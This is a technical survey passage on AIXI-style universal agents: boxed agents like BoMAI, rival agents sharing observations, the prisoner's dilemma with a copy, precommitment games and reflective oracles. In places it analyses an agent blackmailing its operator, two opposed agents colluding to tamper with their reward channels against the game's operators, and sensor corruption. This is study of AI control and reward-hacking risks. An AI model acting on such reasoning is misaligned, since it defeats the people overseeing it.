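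The agent also needs a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes to show it how to explore. The probability of such an episode is $\min\{1,\eta\cdot\mathrm{IG}\}$, where $\eta$ is a constant and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information the agent expects to gain about the world and the mentor's policy. The information-seeker's objective is used here to decide when to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls to zero, because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and the mentor's episodes use it up. In the limit, BoMAI collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, so BoMAI has to simulate the entire world, and Cohen and colleagues call the agent "wildly intractable".

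Even in a sealed room, the agent could become ambitious if it adopts a wrong model of its reward. A model could predict every past reward correctly and still imply that a reward depends on events outside the room. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to models that use more memory. They assume that any accurate model that links reward to outside events needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more extreme.

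There is little evidence for the assumption. Cohen and colleagues found that programs with above-median scores on OpenAI Gym, a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it does not test the claim about accurate models with a false link to the outside world. Cohen and colleagues present the result only as a sign that one can study the assumption empirically.

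The result also holds only in the limit. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on, during the mentor's episodes, that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also consider whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless he gave it high rewards. It would have no reason to withdraw the threat, since its objective does not depend on what happens outside. They answer that BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves the room. This works as long as the operator recognises everything the agent might be using him to do.

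## Thought experiments with rivals that share observations

AIXI's equation has no separate term for other agents. A rival with its own reward is part of the environment, as a trainer or a cable would be. People on forums and mailing lists have proposed thought experiments in which such agents play games against each other or read each other's observations and rewards. Their arguments are mostly informal, but Hutter's definition is exact enough to check many of them with a little arithmetic.

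### Several AIXItls in one room

In the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, a commenter proposed putting several AIXItls in a room. Each would have an input jack for reading the others' observations and rewards, and cameras and mirrors for seeing itself. The commenter hoped that one agent, perhaps after years, would look for the shortest programs that explain both the machines around it and its own percepts, and would find programs that compute all the machines in the same way. When somebody then dropped an anvil on one machine, the others would read garbage from its line, infer that an anvil would do the same to them, and stay away from anvils.

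In the dialogue, the critic Rob B denies that AIXI can make this kind of inference. He contrasts it with a person who wonders what a new hallucinogen would feel like. The person can study others who have taken the drug and apply the results to himself, because he considers himself similar to them. AIXI could predict those other brains just as well, but Rob B argues that it could not apply the results to itself. He adds that even two physically identical AIXI-type agents could never fully understand each other, and that neither could reason directly from its twin's computations to its own.

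The replies to the commenter made similar arguments. When an anvil destroys machine B, machine A's input does not stop, so A only receives an unfamiliar kind of input. AIXItl's class of programs also cannot fit a complete AIXItl, so it cannot fit a duplicate. The commenter answered that many humans believe their minds are separate from matter and still learn from what happens to other people. Unlike AIXI, however, humans can give up that belief.

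AIXI can avoid anvils even though, as the replies correctly say, it cannot represent a future in which it no longer chooses actions. "After an anvil hits a box, that box's percepts turn to garbage and its reward to 0" is a computable statement about percepts. One program might apply this rule to every box in the room and then print the percepts of the agent's own box. Another might make an exception for the agent's box. Both programs fit the evidence until an anvil hits that box, but the exception takes extra bits. If it takes five, AIXI gives the program without the exception about 97% of their combined weight. AIXI can therefore learn from the shared inputs to avoid anvils without learning anything about its own computations.

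Hutter seems to hold a similar view. A later commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, who had discussed the matter with him, reported that he does not expect it to cause trouble in practice, because an agent will learn to model itself by watching its actions through its camera.

The proposal doesn't specify what the broken machine's reward line carries, which matters a great deal to a reward-seeking agent. If the line drops to 0, the others learn to avoid anvils. If it carries random bits, they average 0.5, and an agent that earns 0.3 per step would rather be hit. If a short circuit holds the line at 1, being hit by the anvil looks like the best available outcome.

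The jack must also leave out what a machine reads through its jack, and pass on only what the machine receives from its own sensors and reward line. Otherwise, A's percept would contain all of B's and B's would contain all of A's, so each would have to be longer than the other.

### Whose reward is in the sum

Suppose the jack works and AIXI knows exactly what its rival receives. The rival's reward still arrives as part of the observation $o_k$, and the square bracket in AIXI's equation adds up only the agent's own $r_k$. On its last step, the agent has two options:

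| Action | Reward to the agent | Reward to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| y | 0.7 | 0 |

It picks y because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Knowing the rival's reward better would not change this choice, because the comparison does not use the rival's column.

AIXI therefore treats a rival's reward purely as evidence about something else, which is how a designer might have hoped it would treat its own. That evidence can be useful. In the earlier example with two levers, a free report on lever A was worth 0.3 to an agent with ten steps left. A rival that pulls lever A provides such a report through the jack.

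The rival's reward can also help our agent predict what the rival will do. Suppose the two agents meet for ten rounds, and if the rival receives 0 in any round, it withdraws its help and our agent gets 0.2 in each remaining round. Choosing y at once earns $0.7 + 9\cdot 0.2 = 2.5$. Choosing x every time earns 6.0, and choosing x nine times and then y earns 6.1. An agent that knows the rival's habits will follow the last plan, and an observer might mistake its first nine choices for concern about the rival.

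A designer who wants AIXI to choose x on the last step has to change the reward channel, because sharing information between the agents will not change AIXI's choice. If each agent receives the average of the two agents' rewards, x yields 0.6 and y yields 0.35, so both agents choose x.

### One agent with several bodies

A single AIXI might instead control all the machines in the room. If there are two robots, it has one history, and each of its actions consists of a movement for each robot. It also receives one reward. If that reward is the sum of the two robots' scores, action x is worth 1.2 and action y is worth 0.7, so it picks x. It would prefer an action that gives one robot a score of 1.3 and the other 0, because the total is higher.

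The two arrangements also differ in how they explore. Suppose two separate AIXIs face the same pair of levers with ten steps left, and each sees the other's results after every step. An agent that tries the doubtful lever first expects 7.7, as before. If it pulls the safe lever while its rival tries the doubtful one, it gets the same information a step later and expects 7.8. Each agent would therefore rather leave the trial to the other, but if neither tries in the first step and both try in the second, each expects only 7.5. A single agent with two robots sends either robot to try the doubtful lever and keeps the other on the safe one, for an expected total of 15.5.

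Pooling makes planning harder. Ten robots with four possible movements each have $4^{10}$ joint actions per cycle, which is more than a million. AIXI can search all of them, but a program in AIXItl's vote can run for only $t$ steps.

### When the rival can read the agent's observations

Free information never lowers AIXI's expected reward, but information that a *rival* receives about AIXI can.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0. If neither can predict the other, each earns 0.5 per round on average. If a player's rival predicts their move, the player earns 0.

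Anyone who can carry out AIXI's calculation can predict its actions, because AIXI has no internal randomness. Given the same history, it takes the same action, provided it always breaks ties the same way. To be unpredictable, it needs a source of chance in its observations. For instance, it could watch coin flips through its camera and play whatever the coin shows. The coin no longer helps if the rival can also see the camera feed.

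The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 per round to cut the link, depending on how well the rival predicts its moves. Against a rival that predicts 80% of them, the agent earns 0.2 per round. With 100 rounds left, it would spend up to 60 rounds without reward on cutting the link, because earning 0.5 in each of the other 40 gives the same total of 20 as leaving the link in place. The rival gains whatever the agent loses from the link, so no bargain over it can benefit both.

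The link is harmless if it has a delay of one round, because the rival then sees the coin too late to use it. If the game is changed so that both players win when their choices match, the link becomes valuable. The agent would give up as much as 0.5 per round to keep it, because both players can then follow the same coin and win every time instead of half the time.

Without a secret coin, the game becomes a contest of computing power. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* extends sequence prediction to a game between agents and finds that for agents with enormous resources it is an arms race in computation. His software experiments provide evidence that the same holds for agents with more modest resources. For two AIXItls, this suggests that the one with the larger bounds $t$ and $l$ has an advantage. Shared observations would increase that advantage, since the stronger machine would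 no longer have to guess what the weaker one had seen.

### Opposed rewards and a common interest

In matching pennies, the two rewards always add up to 1, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Game theorists call such games *zero-sum*, because subtracting 1/2 from each reward makes the total zero. Two AIXIs in this position might seem to have no reason to cooperate.

But the total is 1 only as long as the reward channels are intact. If the players alter them so that both lines carry 1, each receives 1 per round instead of an average of 0.5. Either player might want to do this alone, for the reasons that apply to any reward-seeker with access to its channel. What is new is that they can gain by doing it together. Suppose the scoring machine opens only when both players press a switch in the same round, which costs each of them that round's reward. With $n$ rounds left and a probability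 $s$ that the attempt works, pressing is worthwhile if

$$s>\frac{1}{n-1}$$

provided that a failed attempt costs nothing more. With 101 rounds left, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Two agents built as perfect opponents could in this way end up working together against the people who run the game.

One forum participant replied that a true zero-sum game is easy to design on paper. In the proposed design, two agents run on indestructible hypercomputers behind an incorruptible Cartesian boundary. A single signal $s$ crosses the boundary, and the hardware on the far side gives $s$ to one agent and $1-s$ to the other, so no action in the world can raise both rewards. A critic objected that such a boundary assumes away the real difficulty, because something in the world still has to measure $s$. If $s$ stands for the amount of blue in some area, an agent might make the sensor's view blue instead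 of colouring the area itself.

The critic is right about the measurement, but a corrupted sensor does not restore the agents' common interest. Any change to $s$ helps one agent exactly as much as it hurts the other, so they would fight over the sensor instead of the area. The boundary keeps the game zero-sum, but it may no longer be the game the designer intended.

The same participant suggested another pair of opponents, one that maximises phlogiston and one that minimises it. (Early chemists wrongly believed that burning things released this substance.) If both agents are certain that phlogiston exists and have the same theories about where to find it, they will oppose each other everywhere. Such agents have goals about the world instead of a reward channel, so they gain nothing from altering a signal.

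Different horizons can also give rивals a common interest, even behind a perfect boundary. Suppose one agent counts only the first 10 rounds of matching pennies and the other counts 1,000. In ordinary play they expect rewards of 5 and 500. If the second agent loses the first 10 rounds on purpose and wins all the rest, they receive 10 and 990. After round 10, the first agent is indifferent between keeping the agreement and breaking it, because it doesn't count the later rounds.

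### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Hutter's claim that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent with the same bounds on time and length. He wanted a fair and physically possible task that a bounded human could solve and AIXItl could not, with success measured only in reward. His argument concerned an agent that meets its copy. Another participant guessed that he had Gödel's unprovable statements in mind, but he replied that AIXItl would probably do far better than humans at spotting them.

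The game is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Common payoffs are:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the copy does (5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects), so game theorists usually call it the rational choice. But two exact copies in the same situation will make the same choice, so they will either both receive 3 or both receive 1. The worry is that AIXItl would not recognise this symmetry and would defect, receiving 1, while a human who reasoned about his own copy would cooperate and receive 3.

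Whether AIXI defects depends on its weights. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to programs in which the other machine does whatever the agent does. In the remaining programs, the other machine cooperates with probability $p$ regardless of the agent's move. The expected rewards are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3w+3p(1-w)\qquad\text{defect: } w+(1+4p)(1-w)$$

so cooperating is better in a single round if

$$w>\frac{1+p}{3+p}$$

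The threshold is 1/3 if the other programs predict defection with certainty, about 0.43 if they assign both moves equal probability, and 1/2 if they predict cooperation with certainty.

AIXI can give weight to mirroring programs without any theory about copies. An environment program reads the agent's action before it prints the percept, so it can print the agent's own move as the other machine's move. This takes very few bits and no simulation. The program is wrong about causes, because the agent's move does not produce the copy's, but AIXI tests programs only on the percepts they print, and for an exact copy this program prints the right ones. A program that repeats the agent's move may be about as short as one that always prints defection, and which is shorter depends on the universal machine. The definition of AIXI therefore does not imply that it must defect against its copy, even in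 the first round.

### Evidence about the copy

Many theorists want an agent to have a better reason to cooperate than a false theory of causes. In *Re: Status of Superrationality*, Yudkowsky (2003) states a principle he calls the Golden Law. Its descriptive half is that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated outputs, however far apart they are. Its other half is that an agent should choose as if its decision controlled the output of the whole mathematical process it carries out, not just the behavior of one physical machine. He acknowledges that the consensus of game theorists is against him. Another participant had explained the game theorists' view to him, which is that an action can be irrational even though agents who take it end up richer.

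Yudkowsky later developed the idea further in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which represents the decision-maker as a computation whose results can be correlated with those of other computations, and obtains mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating with a copy, because it rates each action by what an agent would expect to be true if it learned that it had taken that action.

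Wyeth and Hutter found evidential reasoning of this kind in a variant of AIXI they call joint AIXI. Because this variant predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, each action it considers changes the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose it has only two hypotheses, equally weighted, that everyone in the room cooperates or that everyone in the room defects. When joint AIXI considers cooperating, the second hypothesis is ruled out because it predicted that the agent would defect. The agent therefore expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

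Ordinary AIXI has no hypotheses about its own action. It would have to reduce these two hypotheses to statements about the other machine alone, which cooperates or defects with equal odds. Cooperating then has an expected value of 1.5 and defecting 3, so AIXI defects. The two agents began with the same information about the other machine and differ only in whether they treat their own choice as evidence about it.

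*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two ways in which agents come to resemble each other enough for such evidence to matter. They may have a common origin, as when several AI systems run on the same base model, or they may independently reach similar solutions to similar tasks. The resemblance need not be perfect. If the other machine makes the same choice as the agent with probability $c$, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth $3c$ and defecting is worth $5-4c$, so cooperating is better when $c$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

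Another way to cooperate requires knowing the rival's program. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play, which makes it possible to cooperate in a single round. An input jack between two AIXItls reveals what the other machine has seen and received, but not how it chooses.

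Similarity to a rival can also be a handicap. In matching pennies, two exact copies with the same observations always make the same choice, so the player who wins when the choices differ loses every round. Some participants in these debates complain that the right choice of game can make any decision rule look good or bad. Recognising its copy would still help the losing player in matching pennies, because it would then know to look for a source of randomness that the other cannot see, such as a private coin flip.

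### Many rounds with the copy

If the game is repeated, AIXI can *learn* that the other machine does what it does. Suppose both machines have defected so far. "It always defects" and "it does what I do" fit this record equally well, and the agent can distinguish them only by cooperating. If the second hypothesis has weight $w$ and $n$ rounds remain, one attempt is worthwhile if

$$w>\frac{1}{2n+1}$$

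This gives the earlier threshold of 1/3 for a single round. The threshold falls to 4.8% with ten rounds left and to 0.5% with a hundred. AIXI tries cooperating for the same reason it tried the doubtful lever. An exact copy does the same in the same round, so each sees the other cooperate.

After a run of mutual cooperation, the agent has the opposite doubt, that the other machine might cooperate no matter what the agent does. Defecting would then earn 5 per round. If this is the only rival hypothesis, the agent will test it by defecting once unless $w$ exceeds $n/(n+1)$, which is about 91% with ten rounds left. The copy runs the same test at the same time. Both receive 1 instead of 3, which rules out unconditional cooperation, and both go back to cooperating.

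An agent that is nearly certain the other machine will make the same choice it does will cooperate even in the last round, since defecting would earn 1 instead of 3. If it cooperated only because the rival would punish defection, it would have no reason to continue in the last round.

This requires the two machines to keep making the same choices. If one camera faces a window and the other a wall, their histories differ, and their choices may too. A single mismatch rules out the strict program "it does what I do", though a looser version such as "it usually does what I do" can survive. The input jack may help here, because it gives both machines the same data with only the labels exchanged.

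### One complicated round

Repeated play therefore weakens the challenge to AIXI, but a single complicated round is harder to dismiss. Suppose each machine must write a 1,000-bit plan, and both are rewarded according to how well the plans fit together. The machines have never met and will not meet again.

If the plans only need to be identical, the mirroring program still works. It copies AIXI's 1,000 bits as easily as a single move, and AIXI can rate every plan on the assumption that its rival writes the same one. But AIXI has played no earlier rounds with this rival that would support the assumption.

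The difficulty grows if the machines have different roles, for example if one plans the left half of a bridge and the other plans the right half. A program that mirrors the agent's own plan then gives the wrong prediction. The agent would have to work out what its own rule would produce in the other role, and no program in its class computes that rule exactly. A human designer, by contrast, can ask himself what he would do on the other side. AIXI may still succeed with an approximate model of its twin, and no theorem shows that it must fail.

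AIXItl's vote can also prevent cooperation, even in the simple version of the game. AIXItl defects if no cooperating program can prove within its bounds that the mirroring hypotheses carry enough weight, even when cooperating has the higher value under the universal mixture.

None of this contradicts Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, which compares the claims that programs can justify under one fixed mixture of environments. Yudkowsky's comparison changes the environment along with the player, because the human meets a human and AIXItl meets an AIXItl. If AIXItl played against the cooperative human, it could defect and receive 5. Still, the challenge describes a possible situation in which a pair of AIXItls might earn less than a pair of humans, and the theorem does not rule that out.

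### The precommitment game

An agent can also lose reward because it cannot bind its own later choices. In a *precommitment game*, somebody inspects the player's program and rewards it for what that program will do later. One simple version has three steps:

1. The player may write a new program into its own memory.
2. A judge reads the memory. He pays the player 10 if the program there will turn down a reward of 1 in the next step, and nothing otherwise.
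3. The judge offers the player the reward of 1.

A player that rewrites itself to refuse the 1 receives 10 in total. An AIXItl whose output goes only to its motors cannot rewrite itself. In the last step, it has nothing left to gain by refusing, so it accepts the 1. The judge foresees this and gives it nothing in the second step, which leaves AIXItl with a total of 1.

The mirroring program from the prisoner's dilemma is not available here. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent saw the copy's move after acting, so a program could make that move depend on the agent's action. In this game, the payment of 10 comes before the refusal. Environment programs read only the actions up to the present step, so none of them can make the payment depend on a later action. Joint AIXI has the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter point out that its predictions ignore the actions it intends for later steps.

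One could connect AIXItl's output to its program memory. If it had learned the rules of the game, it could then write the refusing program and collect the 10. It might even expect 11, because its definition does not specify that its choices in the third step will come from whatever the memory then contains. But the machine no longer runs AIXItl after the first rewrite, so none of Hutter's results apply to its later behaviour. An AIXItl that did not yet know its surroundings would probably replace itself with something useless.

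In a forum debate about such games, one participant argued that this danger threatens any agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its environment. On this view, the winning player wins because its designer knew the rules, not because it better understands its own place in the world. This seems correct for the simple version of the game, since a program that always refuses the 1 needs no understanding.

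Another participant proposed protecting the machine with a backup. AIXItl would output a program certain to halt, the machine would run it, and a fixed routine would then restore AIXItl. The temporary program could refuse the 1 in the third step, and AIXItl would be back in control for the fourth. A stricter judge could defeat this by giving the reward only if the memory contains no backup. AIXItl would then have to weigh the 10 against all the reward it might receive afterwards.

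## What theorems say about universal agents that meet each other

AIXI's prediction guarantee covers only environments that are among its own hypotheses. An environment $\mu$ that contains a second AIXI is generally not among them, because no program computes AIXI and so, in general, no program describes $\mu$. The program length $K(\mu)$ is then infinite, and so is the error bound $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

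In game theory, an agent has a *grain of truth* if its prior gives positive weight to its actual environment, including the other agents in it. Such an agent eventually predicts the whole future of its interaction correctly for the policy it actually follows, a guarantee that two AIXIs lack when they meet. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent with a grain of truth has this guarantee even if the environment keeps changing because other agents in it are learning.

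AIXItl is computable and its algorithm is short, so AIXI has a grain of truth when it plays against an AIXItl in a computable game, and the error bound applies. When two identical AIXItls play each other, their candidate programs don't have enough time to simulate the opponent. Each candidate in AIXItl's vote may run for $t$ steps per cycle, while a whole AIXItl needs about $t\cdot 2^l$. With $t = 10^6$ and $l = 100$, simulating one cycle of the opponent would take about $10^{36}$ steps. The opponent's program has positive weight in the mixture that the candidates' claims refer to, but no candidate can run it within the time limit. A candidate allowed somewhat more than $10^9$ steps per cycle could simulate a much smaller AIXItl, with $t = 1000$ and $l = 20$, leaving aside the smaller agent's search for proofs before the first cycle.

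### What AIXI can still predict

Without a grain of truth, AIXI loses a guarantee, but it may still predict its rival well. Suppose some computable model $\rho$ predicts the rival imperfectly. AIXI's mixture $\xi$ contains $\rho$ with weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, so $\xi$ gives any run of percepts at least $2^{-K(\rho)}$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives it. In logarithms,

$$-\ln \xi(e_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})\;\leq\;K(\rho)\ln 2\;-\;\ln\rho(e_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

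This holds whether or not any program can compute the rival. For example, suppose $\rho$ is 1,000 bits long and gives the rival's actual move a probability of 90% in every round, and the move determines the rest of the percept. Over 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is $693 + 1054 = 1747$, or about 0.175 per round. AIXI therefore gives the actual moves a geometric mean probability of at least 84%. Over 100,000 rounds, the figure is 89%. In the long run, AIXI predicts the rival about as well as the best computable approximation does.

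The accuracy of that approximation depends on the rival. A second AIXI that ends up defecting in every round is as easy to predict as a program that always prints "defect". A rival that keeps changing its play to avoid prediction may have no good computable approximation.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players who know the rules of an infinitely repeated game but not each other's policies. If every player has a grain of truth and always chooses the best plan under its own beliefs, their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, a player can gain at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ that way.

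Beliefs that satisfy the theorem's condition are hard to find. Suppose agent 1 considers some set of policies for agent 2 and works out its own best policy. If this policy is missing from the set that agent 2 considers for agent 1, we can add it. But then agent 2's beliefs change, so its best policy may change too, and the new policy may be missing from agent 1's set. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policies of agents who consider that whole class.

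Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until some round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of them has no set round and defects only after the other player does. Whatever weights a player gives to these policies, its best plan is to cooperate until the other seems too likely to defect soon, and then to defect. This plan is also in the class, so both players have a grain of truth, and they eventually either both cooperate forever or both defect forever.

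If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains the best plan. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, and AIXI is the extreme case. Simply adding AIXI to its own class would change the mixture, and therefore the agent.

### An oracle for programs that use it

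Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that can flip coins and use the same device. A query consists of a program $T$, an input and a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on that input is greater than $p$, and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

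One can try to contradict the oracle with a program $T$ that queries whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle returns yes with probability $q$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q$ is below 1/2, then $1-q$ is above 1/2, so the oracle has to say yes every time. But then $q$ would be 1.
- If $q$ is above 1/2, then $1-q$ is below 1/2, so the oracle has to say no every time. But then $q$ would be 0.
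- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, then $T$ outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's only consistent answer is a coin flip. In effect, $T$ plays matching pennies against the oracle, and the coin flip is the equilibrium of that game.

Some programs never output anything, and the oracle may assign their missing probability to either answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Leike and colleagues add that one of them is limit computable. At stage $k$, their algorithm picks rounded answers to the first $k$ queries, runs the programs for $k$ steps and checks the answers for contradictions. If it cannot extend its answers consistently, it goes back and revises earlier ones. It returns to each stage only finitely often, so every answer eventually settles.

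### A class that contains its own agents

The new class consists of all environments that a program can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle. It includes every computable environment. Leike and colleagues prove that the weighted mixture over the class is also in the class, with the oracle supplying the probabilities for programs that never halt.

The agent also needs a way to choose its best action. If the actions are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1, one can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

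$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and ask the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. For values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. The oracle thus spares the agent the test for exact ties that helps to make ordinary AIXI so hard to compute.

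The class therefore contains its own Bayesian agents and computable games between several of them. When such an agent, often called reflective AIXI, meets others of its kind, it has a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives positive probability to the environment it actually faces. It differs from AIXI only in its class of hypotheses and still maximises its own expected reward.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that because a limit computable reflective oracle exists, one can write an algorithm for reflective AIXI that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. They consider this a better computability result than any shown for AIXI. But nobody knows how long the algorithm needs to get close to the right answer, and reflective AIXI remains a model of intelligence with unlimited computation. The results do not apply to AIXItl, which has fixed limits on computation and no oracle.

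### When the agents reach equilibrium

Whether these agents reach an equilibrium depends on what they know at the start and how they explore.

| What the agents know at the start | How they choose | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The game and everyone's policies | Optimally | They play an exact Nash equilibrium |
| The rules of a repeated game | Optimally under their beliefs | They approach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium |
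| Neither the game nor the policies | Optimally under their beliefs | They may never reach one |
| Neither the game nor the policies | By Thompson sampling | They approach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium |

Leike and colleagues treated the result for agents who know the game's rules as a direct consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the earlier paper did not state or prove this case fully correctly, and they supply a proof. They construct one mixture policy that gives positive weight to every policy in the class, and each player uses it to predict the others. They find it surprising that equilibria with random moves, like the one in matching pennies, arise even though nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomise. The oracle's construction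 allows randomness when two actions are equally good.

If the agents also have to learn the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough. In Leike and colleagues' example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. Agent 1, who wins if the pennies match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. Agent 2 always plays heads, so agent 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and agent 2 wins 1/3. Given what the other is doing, each could win every round, agent 1 by always playing heads and agent 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads. Their beliefs include the truth, but each has a dogmatic prior that keeps it to its routine, so neither acts in a way that would reveal that truth.

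*Thompson sampling* overcomes such priors by exploring at random. From time to time, the agent draws one environment, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and acts as if that environment were real until the next draw. If a dogmatic prior puts 99% of its weight on the threat of "hell", about one draw in a hundred selects an environment without that threat.

Leike and colleagues prove that, for agents of this kind, the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. The theorem covers any agents in the class that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that the expected gap between what they earn and the best they could still earn shrinks to zero. Wyeth and colleagues confirm the result with more complete proofs and show that limit computable policies can achieve it in every computable game.

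The theorem allows some poor outcomes. The agents learn only about situations that occur, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody has made. As with BayesExp, an agent in a trap it cannot escape also counts as playing its best response. An equilibrium also need not be cooperative. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two Thompson samplers may defect forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

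### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can model its rival's decision procedure but has no beliefs about its own next action. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, which does have such beliefs. It plans only one step ahead and relies on a forecast of its own behaviour for later steps. As it learns to forecast its own one-step planning, it effectively plans two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

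Self-AIXI works only if its actual policy is among the policies it considers, which is a grain of truth problem about itself. Catt and colleagues left this problem open, and Wyeth and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles. The proof that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's also needs a further condition, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that this condition is false for universal mixtures. That paper avoids the condition by letting the agent plan further ahead as time goes on.

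Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about a rival from its own choice. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI combines them in one distribution, but that distribution contains only hypotheses that are easier to compute than joint AIXI's own actions. The agent therefore lacks a grain of truth even when it is alone, which is why Wyeth and Hutter analysed its actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

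*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* repairs this by giving the hypotheses access to an oracle. Each hypothesis is a *universe* $\lambda$, a program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The oracle can be a reflective oracle or a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agent's own predictive mixture. The inductor leaves out the probability of programs that never print anything, which a reflective oracle may assign arbitrarily. The drawback is that all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

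As in joint AIXI, each action the agent considers changes the weights of its hypotheses. If it takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weight of universe $\lambda$ becomes

$$w(\lambda\mid h\,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

where $\lambda(a\mid h)$ is the probability that $\lambda$ gave to the action and $\rho(a\mid h)$ is the average over all universes. Universes that predicted the action gain weight.

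This matters only if the agent's beliefs are *coupled*, meaning that its own policy carries information about the rest of the universe. Suppose the agent thinks that it and its rival are each 50% likely to cooperate, but 80% likely to make the same choice. Choosing to cooperate then raises its estimate that the rival will cooperate from 50% to 80%. If it thought the choices were independent, the estimate would stay at 50%. The paper proves that an optimally planning agent with decoupled beliefs behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

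### When similar agents cooperate

The paper gives an exact condition for one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator 0. Each agent counts only the current round's reward, so the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choice.

The agent gives a prior probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the rival is an identical copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the rival's policy is an independent draw from some fixed distribution. Two such agents with the same prior really are copies, but they have to learn this from their moves. Let $m$ be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made all the moves so far. If the rival is a copy, its moves need no further explanation. If it is independent, it made the same moves as the agent by coincidence,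 which has probability $m$. The agent's current belief that it faces a copy is therefore

$$c=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

A short calculation shows that the rival is more likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if it defects, and that the difference is exactly $c$. A higher chance of the rival's cooperation is worth 2 per unit of probability, while defecting always earns 1 more against a given move. The agent therefore cooperates if $2c > 1$, which is the same as

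$$\alpha>\frac{m}{1+m}$$

In the first round $m = 1$, so the agent cooperates only if it assigns a probability above 1/2 to facing a copy. After that, each round in which both agents make the same move lowers $m$ or leaves it unchanged. Suppose that 5% of the random policies defect forever, and that each round of mutual defection rules out half of the others. With $\alpha = 0.1$, both agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. With $\alpha = 0.04$, they defect forever, because $m$ never falls below 0.05, so the threshold never falls below about 0.048.

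Oddly, it is repeated defection that leads these agents to cooperate. Each round of it is evidence that they are alike.

The paper also shows that an ordinary agent, which has no beliefs about its own actions, can start cooperating under the same condition. Its prior must give weight $\alpha$ to an environment that copies its move. Like the mirroring program described earlier, this environment is a false theory of causes. In general environments, where percepts may depend on actions in any way, the two kinds of agent can reach the same subjective equilibria.

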